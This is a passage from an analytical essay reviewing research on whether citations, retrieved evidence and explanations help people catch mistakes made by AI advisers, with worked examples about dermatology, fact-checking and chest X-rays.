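| The five released in 2026 | 35.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.1% |

Newer models do much better, but even GPT-5.5 got every detail right in fewer than half of its references. Some of the other references identified a real paper but got a detail such as the year wrong, which wastes a reader's time but does less harm than an invented paper. These figures probably overstate the problem for assistants that search first, because they can copy the details from the paper they retrieved. Such an assistant can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, an error that Topaz and colleagues' categories don't cover.

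Readers most need reliable citations when a claim is false. Ahmed and Islam (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, asked eight models to judge 17 causal claims in medicine and support their judgements with published research. The models recognized most of the true claims, but they often failed to reject unsupported ones and often failed to provide valid articles. With only 17 claims, the study is preliminary, but it suggests that a model may agree with a doctor's mistaken hunch and add references to it.

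Giving the model the passages helps but doesn't solve the problem. To test their explanations, Xing and colleagues hid the citations to one passage and asked people to find the sentences that should cite it. If a model has cited accurately, people should be able to put the citations back. The best score was about 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed sentences and wrongly chosen ones. That score came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models would probably do better. Some of the mistakes may also have been the readers' rather than the model's.

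### Links that most people don't open

Even an accurate citation can correct a mistake only if somebody reads it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults to answer eight questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether or not more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered four correctly. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

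| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Opened a source when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | – |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 22.1% |

The third column shows over-reliance, which is high throughout because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points without an explanation and by about 6 with one.

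Sources without an explanation protected people best against wrong answers, but as with the house prices, the best design depends on how often the assistant is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong ones by 8.7. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, they would make more correct decisions with both than with sources alone once the assistant's accuracy exceeded about 57%. Current assistants easily exceed that on many factual questions.

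When sources were available, participants opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the display and on whether Theta was right. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could.

When Theta was wrong, people without sources answered correctly in 19.5% of cases. People who had sources but opened none were right in 24.2%, and people who opened one were right in 37.0%. A little over half of the total improvement came from the quarter of cases in which someone clicked. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already doubtful, so this doesn't prove that reading the source caused the improvement. The small gain among people who opened nothing could be chance, or they may have learned something from the web addresses visible on the screen.

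Even 37% is a poor score when the correct answer is often one click away. Some people may have opened a page without finding the relevant figure. In an earlier part of the research, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They checked sources in 30 instances, and in four of those they still agreed with a wrong answer.

### What an unread source does

Sources can affect a decision even when nobody opens them. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible because it had sources, and 29 said they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no sources. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two thirds of those answers were wrong.

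Sources are a sign that an answer is right only if right answers have them more often than wrong ones, and in this experiment they didn't. To get links for Theta's wrong answers, the researchers asked Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, why each wrong answer was correct. It returned real, relevant pages that tended to contain accurate information, so people who read them could discover the mistake, but people who only noticed that there were three links learned nothing about whether Theta was right.

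Kim and colleagues didn't test invented or irrelevant sources. They suspect that such sources could make matters worse by lending credibility to an answer without giving readers any way to correct it. The benefit they found therefore applies to assistants whose sources are as good as those in the experiment.

Some people also take a citation as an account of how the model reached its answer. Nine of the 16 people who thought aloud regarded ChatGPT's explanations as at least somewhat faithful, and two of them gave the sources as their reason. One said that a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". This implication is false if the system searches for sources only after answering.

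### Evidence on the same screen

People read far more of the evidence when it is already in front of them. For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 people online to judge the output of a fact-checking program. Each person saw eight claims about science, health or politics, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had labelled each claim true or false. The screen showed the label, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show excerpts from articles about the claim.

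The experiment had a 3 × 2 × 2 design that varied the kind of explanation, whether the verdict was right or wrong, and whether the program's certainty was above or below 50%. One group read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the program's uncertainty, which described where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim and with each other. The third group read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty. Everyone saw eight verdicts, two for each combination of correctness and certainty.

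In a small trial, Warren and colleagues first asked participants directly whether claims were true, but people often read the documents and ignored the program. The researchers therefore changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Participants in the revised study imagined that they were about to publish an assessment, and chose between using the program's prediction and doing more research.

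| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Used the prediction when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Reported using the evidence | 64.8% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Reported using the explanation | 59.5% | 61.4% | 34.4% |

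Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In each group, people reported using the evidence more often than anything else on the screen, including the verdict and the certainty score. In the group shown the uncertainty explanation, though, people reported using the evidence only slightly more than the explanation, and the difference could be due to chance.

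People who had an explanation were much less likely to open every document, but they reported using the evidence about as often as people who had no explanation. They may have felt that one document was enough, or they may have counted the passages quoted in the explanation as evidence.

Across all groups, participants used the prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. About 69% of their decisions were good, counting both using a right prediction and researching a wrong one as good decisions. The three groups hardly differed on this measure, and their rates of over-reliance did not differ significantly. The groups also did not differ in confidence. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement, but there is no sign that the explanations improved decisions once the documents were available.

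Explanations caused over-reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence may prevent this. That is plausible, but every participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment had the evidence, so it can't show what would have happened without it. A fourth group with explanations and no documents would have tested the idea. The participants' choices also differed, since Kim and colleagues' had to commit to an answer, while Warren and colleagues' could avoid a mistake by asking for more research.

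### Who reads the evidence

In a questionnaire after the task, participants rated whether the program was competent, honest and safe to depend on. Those who rated it higher used its explanations somewhat more often (*r* = 0.26) and the documents somewhat less often (*r* = −0.29). The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation. Both correlations are weak, since the ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in the use of explanations and 8% in the use of documents.

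Distrust plausibly leads people to check the program's claims. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If this is typical, the people who trust the program most are the least likely to check, though they most need to see its mistakes. But checking could also have lowered trust, because people who found errors when they read the documents would rate the program lower afterwards.

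Another set of correlations in the paper is inconsistent. Over all participants, a higher score went with following the program more often (*r* = 0.425), but the reported correlation is negative within each of the three groups. These figures can't all be right, because the groups had nearly the same average scores and followed the program about equally often. The weaker correlations come from the same analysis, so they deserve some caution too.

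*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers that reprints the final version of the study, also compares individual decisions. People followed the program 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% of the time when they didn't. The program was right half the time, so less agreement was not in itself better. The comparison would be more useful if it separated right predictions from wrong ones.

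Convenience probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Kim and colleagues' participants had to leave the page and search a website for the relevant fact, while Warren and colleagues' could open a short excerpt beside the claim. The fact-checking task may also have felt more serious, but seriousness alone is unlikely to make people check sources. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues mention, people clicked on links only about 7% of the time, even for health questions.

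The two experiments also showed people different parts of a citation. Theta's users saw where the information came from but not the text itself, while the fact-checkers saw the text without the source's name, which Warren and colleagues hid to keep people's opinions of particular outlets out of the experiment. They told participants to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. Many participants still found it hard to trust a document without knowing its source, and some tried to guess its quality from the format or the language. Most often they looked for statistics, which they took as a sign of a respectable source.

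The results may not carry over to other settings. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, and the excerpts were much shorter than a clinical guideline. The model was mid-sized, with 14 billion parameters, and a more capable one might write more persuasive explanations of wrong verdicts. The study also used only eight claims, two for each combination of correctness and certainty, so one unusually easy or confusing claim could have shifted the results.

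### Doctors and assistants that cite

Doctors already have assistants that cite sources, such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions typed in ordinary language. The company's chief executive describes it as a search engine that always provides sources, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review from the University of Toronto (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026). Even if it always does, the sources may not support the answers, and doctors may not read them.

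Clinicians who have evaluated its answers found them mostly accurate. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries entered standard searches about ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave a lower score, 75%, for argument and evidence. Searches from the United States matched treatment guidelines better than those from elsewhere. The raters were also the study's authors, and good sources are presumably easiest to find for common conditions. They judged the answers without using them to treat patients, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a busy doctor would open the references or make better decisions after doing so.

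Careful checking takes time that doctors rarely have. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers took 10 to 60 minutes per review to evaluate and fact-check the models' answers to background questions. A favourable review, also called *OpenEvidence*, praises the tool for letting doctors request evidence without spending hours sifting through articles. That is useful, but a doctor who uses the tool to avoid reading articles is unlikely to read the ones it cites.

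Doctors who do open a paper may also judge it by the wrong features. *Influence of research evidence on the use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, an interview study that did not involve AI, found that clinicians often judged a study by its sample size, funding or *p*-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce such a result. They paid less attention to whether its design could support its conclusion. The fact-checkers trusted statistics in a similar way. A large trial could therefore convince a doctor who reads it, despite a serious flaw in its design.

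## When does evidence let a person catch the adviser's mistakes?

A doctor who opens the guideline behind an answer will catch a mistake only if the guideline lets her tell that the answer is wrong. In their general theory, Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. They consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" for a single decision.

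This partly favors evidential explanations, which don't describe the model anyway. But much evidence doesn't meet the theory's standard. For example, five similar moles don't establish what the patient has.

### Checking a path through a maze

Their main example is a program that reports whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it outputs only "yes", a person can either accept the answer and do no better than the program, or solve the maze herself and do no better than she would alone. If the program also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept the paths that pass and work only on the mazes where the program failed. This could make her more accurate than either the program or she would be alone, even if the program is less accurate than she is.

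Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to a *certificate*, which in computer science is a piece of information that makes an answer quick to check. Suppose someone asks whether you can color the dots of a network with three colors so that no two connected dots match. Every known method of finding such a coloring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone given a coloring can check it by looking at each connection once. The analogy is loose because computers, unlike people, solve mazes quickly, but the person's effort is what matters in decision support.

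Even in a maze, checking a suggested path can show whether that path works but can't rule out others. If the path crosses a wall, the person still has to search for another. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them proves very little. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would solve this, though a person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

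Highlighted text lets a person check some answers but not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm settles where Albert Einstein was born. A highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. That highlight may still be faithful, since the sentence may be what led the model to answer "positive". In contrast, the maze program's path would be just as easy to check even if the program had guessed its answer and found the path afterwards.

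Fok and Weld limit this claim to a single, isolated decision. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a model is good at and help engineers find its faults.

### Does the theory predict the results?

The main evidence for the theory is the table of 29 comparisons that showed how rarely researchers had tested similar cases. For each comparison, Fok and Weld recorded whether the explanation let people verify the program's answer and whether people and program achieved complementary performance.

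| Explanation enables verification | Complementary performance | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but a confidence score without the explanation also achieved it | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The perfect fit is a reason for caution, because Fok and Weld assigned the marks themselves and give no rule for judging, without knowing how the experiment came out, whether an explanation enables verification. In four of the five successes, the explanation was a written rationale for the answer to a question, but some of the failures also used written rationales. There may be good reasons to mark them differently, but the table would be much stronger evidence if people who hadn't seen the results had done the marking.

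The marks for performance are also open to dispute. One of the five successes is Feng and Boyd-Graber's experiment with trivia questions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld also co-wrote, had listed the same experiment among those without complementary performance, because the program reportedly outplayed top trivia players.

Fok and Weld also describe verification as a matter of degree. They suggest that a line covering 90% of the path might still help if it makes checking easy enough. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any explanation that works can be said to have enabled enough verification.

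### Evidence that only shifts the odds

Many decisions have no certificate. Nobody can verify today whether a prisoner will commit another crime, and Fok and Weld conclude that explanations have limited use in such cases. But a person can catch mistakes without verifying anything, as some simple arithmetic shows. It needs four numbers:

- *a* is the share of the program's advice that is right.
- *h* is the person's accuracy on the cases where she sets the advice aside and decides for herself.
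- *d* is the share of wrong advice that she sets aside.
- *f* is the share of right advice that she sets aside.

The accuracy of person and program together is then

team accuracy = a(1 − f) + h[af + (1 − a)d]

The first term counts the correct advice the dermatologist accepts, and the second counts the cases she decides correctly herself. Suppose the program is right about 80 of 100 lesions, and she is right about 70% of the lesions she decides herself. She ignores the advice and decides for herself whenever something in the evidence looks odd to her. The table compares evidence that tends to look odd when the program is wrong with evidence that looks odd at random.

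| | Informative evidence | Uninformative evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice set aside (*d*) | 60%, or 12 of 20 | 20%, or 4 of 20 |
| Right advice set aside (*f*) | 10%, or 8 of 80 | 20%, or 16 of 80 |
| All advice set aside | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Chance that advice she sets aside is wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Team accuracy | 86% | 78% |

She rejects the program's advice equally often in both columns. With the informative evidence, she beats the program's 80%, and with the other she falls below it. The informative evidence never proves a diagnosis, but it raises the chance that the program is wrong from 20% to 60%. That is enough for her to improve on the program, because of the 20 lesions where she rejects its advice, it is right about only 8 and she is right about 14. Her accuracy would be highest, at 94%, with full verification (*d* at 100% and *f* at zero), but much weaker evidence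 also helps.

The formula assumes that her accuracy on the cases she takes over doesn't depend on whether the program was right about them. That is often false, because a lesion the program gets wrong may well be hard for her too. If she got only 40% of those 20 lesions right, her accuracy with the informative evidence would be 80%, no better than the program alone. The formula also assumes that she can set the advice aside and still reach the same answer. If there are only two answers and rejecting one means choosing the other, she is right exactly when the program was wrong, and the two results become 84% and 68%.

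Under the original assumptions, a person can beat the program only if *d* is more than a(1 − h) / [h(1 − a)] times *f*. This threshold is about 1.7 in this example and about 8 for a program that is right 95% of the time. A person therefore needs much more discriminating evidence to improve on a better program.

### When a confidence score does as well

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and examples on which people and the program were about equally accurate, so that people had a fair chance of improving on it. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for the experiment and paid a bonus for scores higher than anyone could get by always following the program.

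In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive. They scored 82% alone, and the program scored 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the program's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words, which was not a significant difference. Book reviews and logic questions from a law school entrance test gave the same overall pattern. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the program's answer made people do worse when the program was wrong. In the formula's terms, the explanations lowered both *f* and *d*.

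Book reviews were a partial exception. When the program misjudged a review, people who saw highlights scored 5% higher than people who saw only the confidence score. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the program's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Bansal and colleagues also tested something close to evidence for each answer by highlighting both the most positive and the most negative words. In another version, the highlights for the answer the program didn't recommend appeared only when the program was unsure. People then agreed with the uncertain advice less often, as intended, but their scores didn't improve significantly. A person who rightly doubts the program still has to find the correct answer, and highlights may not help with that.

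Confidence scores can help people catch an adviser's mistakes, even though a score only indicates how likely the advice is to be right and doesn't let anyone verify it. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's claim, which is about what explanations add.

### What checking costs

Even decisive evidence helps a person catch a mistake only if they check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a wrong answer. If so, over-reliance is a choice that designers can influence by making checking easier.

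They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated program picked the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies. In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the program's answer alone or its answer with the path to that exit highlighted. When the program was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy also rose. This fits the argument about effort, because people can find the exit of a small maze about as easily as they can check the path, but in a large maze checking is much less work.

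Later experiments varied the difficulty of the explanations and the pay for correct answers. Some people got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. The harder an explanation was to follow, the less it reduced over-reliance. Higher pay made people less likely to follow wrong advice.

Mistakes were unusually easy to see in these mazes because every wrong answer came with a line that crossed a wall. A wrong diagnosis may instead come with five past cases that look reasonable. The experiments show that people will use decisive evidence if it saves them enough effort, but they can't show how often evidence is decisive in real decisions.

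The formula may also explain why people stop checking good advisers. Suppose a check catches every wrong answer and never rejects a right one. If the program is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, she gains one extra correct answer for about every 7 cases she checks. If the program is right 98% of the time, she has to check about 71 cases for the same gain. A busy doctor may reasonably decide checking isn't worth the time, unless a single missed mistake could do great harm.

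Designers can also use cognitive forcing, for example by making people wait for the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which Miller cites, found that this reduced over-reliance and that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people in that experiment also followed right advice less often. Forcing raised both *d* and *f*, so its value depends on how good the program is, as with the house prices.

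### Written arguments and logic questions

More recent experiments suggest that the same kind of explanation can help with one task and not with another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 students visual puzzles where they picked the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and finally an explanation, either in words or as a map of the important parts of the image. They could change their answer at each step.

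Seeing the model's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%. In a second experiment with 100 other students, no form of support was significantly better than the model's answer alone.

The third experiment used ten logic questions from the law school test, with 20 students in each group. The model answered six correctly. "Recovered" means a student rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

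| What came with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An argument written by a person | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An argument written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's arguments helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones, which explanations rarely do. Students who read them scored higher than the model's own 60%. No group worked without help, so we can't tell whether they also scored higher than they would have alone. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The accuracy result is safer because the advantage was also significant in separate comparisons with each of the other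 groups.

This is a problem for the table of 29 comparisons. Fok and Weld marked written arguments for law school questions as not enabling verification, either because of Bansal and colleagues' results or at least in agreement with them. If a different argument for the same kind of question does help, a supporter of the theory can still say that this one enabled verification, but only after seeing the result.

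The human-written arguments came from the earlier experiment, in which one of the researchers wrote a short, logical case for each wrong option. A model's argument for its own wrong answer may contain a false step that a careful reader can find. If that is why students recovered more often, faithfulness may matter more than Fok and Weld allow, because an explanation that preserves faulty reasoning gives readers a chance to spot it. Nobody has tested this, and a model's written argument need not match how it reached its answer.

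The visual puzzle results also suggest a risk in leaving the whole decision to people. Students who saw the model's probabilities scored 60.5%. Cohen and colleagues calculated that these students would have scored 69.5% under a simple rule that accepts the model's answer when its first choice is much more probable than its second, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. They tested the rule afterwards on the same answers, so it may not do as well on new ones.

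### The most an ideal user could gain

An explanation can fail because people use it badly or because it contains nothing they need. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to tell these apart by calculating the expected score of an ideal user, who knows exactly how often each outcome goes with each piece of information and always makes the best choice. The *value of information* is how much the information raises that user's expected score.

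To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that 60 of 100 moles are harmless and that an ideal user gets the following scores with different information.

| Information | Best possible accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Only that 60% of moles are harmless | 60% |
| The labels of five similar cases | 80% |
| The dermatologist's own unaided answers | 85% |
| Her answers and the five labels | 87% |
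| The full photograph | 90% |

The labels add only 2 points to what the dermatologist already knows, although on their own they raise the best possible score by 20 points. She could gain another 3 points from information in the photograph that she has missed, but the display can help with those only by making her see more in the photograph. If an experiment with this display found no benefit, better training in how to read the labels could recover at most 2 points.

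Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the facts of the case and the model's output can't help an ideal user who already has both, because she could work out anything it contains herself. Such explanations can therefore help people only because people don't extract everything from the facts they have.

This result applies less well to evidence from outside the case. The ideal user already knows how moles of every appearance turned out, so she learns nothing from the biopsy results of five past patients. A real dermatologist hasn't memorized the archive, so she may learn something from those results, or from a guideline she has never read.

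Guo and colleagues applied the method to the beer and book reviews and found that most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people had already used in their own answers. If the researchers had known this beforehand, they could have predicted the disappointing result.

In a second set of experiments, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews without help. Showing them two similar past reviews raised their accuracy by 8 points and highlighting words as an explanation raised it by 10, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. These estimates overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanations, such as closer reading.

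The researchers also analyzed chest X-rays and the decision whether to take a biopsy. Similar past cases contained more useful information than feature-importance scores, but much less than the X-rays and other patient data. None of the explanations added much to the doctors' decisions, which the researchers inferred from written radiology reports. They also had to sort complex data such as X-rays into broad groups to make the calculation possible, so the ideal user's score is an estimate.

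Guo and colleagues use this framework to argue against the verifiability theory. An explanation can be useful without revealing anything about the answer. For example, showing the same notice for every patient that the program is often wrong doesn't help a doctor verify any diagnosis, but it may lead her to rely on information that she has and the program lacks.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

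*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of individual results, so a value of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the first set.

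| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Person and AI together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person and AI together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In the earlier review, the combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In the second case, people apparently lost more by rejecting the AI's correct advice than they gained by catching its mistakes.

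The two reviews seem to disagree about explanations. According to Guo and colleagues, about half of the results in the first review came from experiments with explanations, and the explanations did not significantly improve decisions. In the second, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). But Vaccaro and colleagues mention no such advantage over whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Explanations may simply have made people follow the AI more often, as in the older experiments with stronger models.

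The link may also have other causes, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The analysis also did not correct for the number of factors it tested. In the newer review, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its comparison with the better of the person and the AI working alone uses 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured how the AI did alone. The review covers writing and other creative work as well as decisions, and results varied greatly, so neither average can predict what will happen in a particular clinic.

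### How to measure appropriate reliance

Researchers call reliance "appropriate" when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, but they measure this in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that about half measured over-reliance and under-reliance as the earlier experiments did. These measures don't show whether the advice had any influence, since a person who agrees with a wrong answer may have made the same mistake on her own.

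About as many studies used two newer measures, which require people to answer once before seeing the advice and once after. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their right answer when the advice was wrong. The dermatologist's program was right about 12 lesions that she got wrong, and she was right about 7 that it got wrong. If she switches in 9 of the 12 cases and keeps her answer in 4 of the 7, the measures are 75% and 57%. She then gets 86 of the 100 lesions right, one more than the program.

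Neither measure counts the 8 lesions for which she and the program gave the same wrong answer. If the similar cases led her to correct 3 of them, she would finish with 89 right, but neither measure would change. A study that reports only these two measures could miss one of the main benefits of showing evidence.

Fok and Weld raise a different objection, which applies to any measure based on how a case turned out. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the program gives the same advice on both, but the first borrower repays and the second defaults. Following the advice then counts as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although the person deciding could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the program or her own judgment, given what she could know at the time.

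Even perfect reliance may achieve little. In one example, a program identifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations always show whether it is right. With its help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both catch every mistake the program makes, but Blake often can't supply the right answer.

In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, forcing people to think tended to improve appropriate reliance, while explanations by example had no clear effect. But 20 of the 22 studies used novices, who may lack the knowledge to see that a retrieved case doesn't match. An experienced dermatologist might notice at once, but experiments with crowd workers can't establish whether she would.

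## How can accurate evidence mislead?

A dermatologist can check every case a program retrieves, confirm that each biopsy result is correct and each resemblance is real, and still be misled. Their value as evidence depends on how the program chose them. If it chose them because they match its label, they would have looked much the same even if the label were wrong.

### Three melanomas every time

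Suppose a program labels 30 skin lesions "malignant", and 18 of them are. With each label, it shows a dermatologist the three most similar melanomas in its archive, all correctly diagnosed by biopsy. She sees three melanomas for every labeled lesion, including the 12 harmless ones, so the three diagnoses leave the chance that a labeled lesion is malignant at 60%.

Now suppose the program shows the five closest cases whatever their diagnosis. At least four of the five are malignant for 80% of malignant lesions but only 10% of harmless ones.

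| | Malignant lesions | Harmless lesions | Chance of malignancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the search | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| At least four of the five cases are malignant | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Three or fewer are malignant | 4 | 72 | 5% |

This display is informative because it could have shown a different result. Four or more malignant cases have a weight of evidence of log(0.8/0.1), or +2.08. The three melanomas have a weight of log(1/1), or zero, because they appear after every "malignant" label.

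The screen may not show the dermatologist which kind of display she is looking at. If she gives the three melanomas the weight that four out of five unfiltered cases would deserve, her estimate will rise from 60% to 92%, because she has in effect counted the program's label twice.

She could still learn something from the pictures, since the three closest melanomas might look nothing like her patient's mole. But this safeguard weakens as archives grow. Suppose each melanoma in the archive has a 0.5% chance of closely resembling a given harmless mole, independently of the others. The program can then find three convincing look-alikes for about 1% of harmless moles if the archive has 100 melanomas, and for about 88% if it has 1,000.

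Unfiltered retrieval doesn't select cases by the model's verdict, but the archive itself holds only a selection of cases. If a hospital mainly stores lesions that looked suspicious enough to remove, four of the five pictures retrieved for a harmless mole might be malignant 40% of the time instead of 10%. The same five pictures would then indicate a 33% chance of malignancy rather than 67%. Developers could measure this by running the search on lesions with known outcomes, and print beside the pictures how often lesions with such results turned out to be cancerous.

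### Correct findings beside a wrong diagnosis

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a wrong diagnosis comes with a largely correct explanation. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of support: the program's suggested finding alone, the finding with a written explanation, the finding with a saliency map, or the finding with both. The suggested finding was right 70% of the time.

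The written explanations were close to evidence because they described what the X-ray showed, such as where an abnormality was and how large, in the style of a radiologist's report. The saliency maps described the model instead. But the model chose its diagnosis first and then wrote an explanation to support it, with the diagnosis as part of the input.

Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, regardless of whether the diagnosis was right. When the advice is wrong, Kayser and colleagues call its explanation "misleading" if it scores in the upper half and "revealing" if it scores in the lower half and so helps expose the error. In one misleading case, the program wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanation highly. This can easily happen because a cloudy patch in an X-ray has several possible causes, and a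 program can describe the patch correctly while naming the wrong cause.

Readers who saw misleading text were about 10% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than readers who saw no explanation. Across all the wrong advice, readers with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than readers with both text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than readers with a map alone. Yet readers liked the text best. They also thought the program with maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the advice for both.

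Adding a map to the text helped most when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In those cases, readers who saw both the map and the text were 6.3 points more accurate than readers who saw no explanation. When the quality didn't match, showing both didn't help and may have done some harm.

The upper half of the ratings includes explanations with some errors, so the experiment did not test perfectly accurate evidence. The model's design also dates from 2022. Newer models write better reports and are probably wrong less often, but better writing could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

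### Heat maps of a biased model

A larger experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, is sometimes cited as proof that explanations can't protect doctors from bad advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had to decide whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

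Without a model's help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. Jabbour and colleagues also built deliberately biased models, one of which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 with one. The difference of about two points could be due to chance, but a benefit of up to seven points is also consistent with the results.

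These explanations were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, not evidence about the patient's disease. For the biased models, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realize that bone density is a poor sign of pneumonia, and conclude that the advice was unreliable. Most evidently did not get that far. Comparing the patient with five similar patients whose diagnoses were known would have been a different task, which the experiment didn't test. But in either task, a clue to a mistake is probably of little use if clinicians have to work out for themselves that it is a clue.

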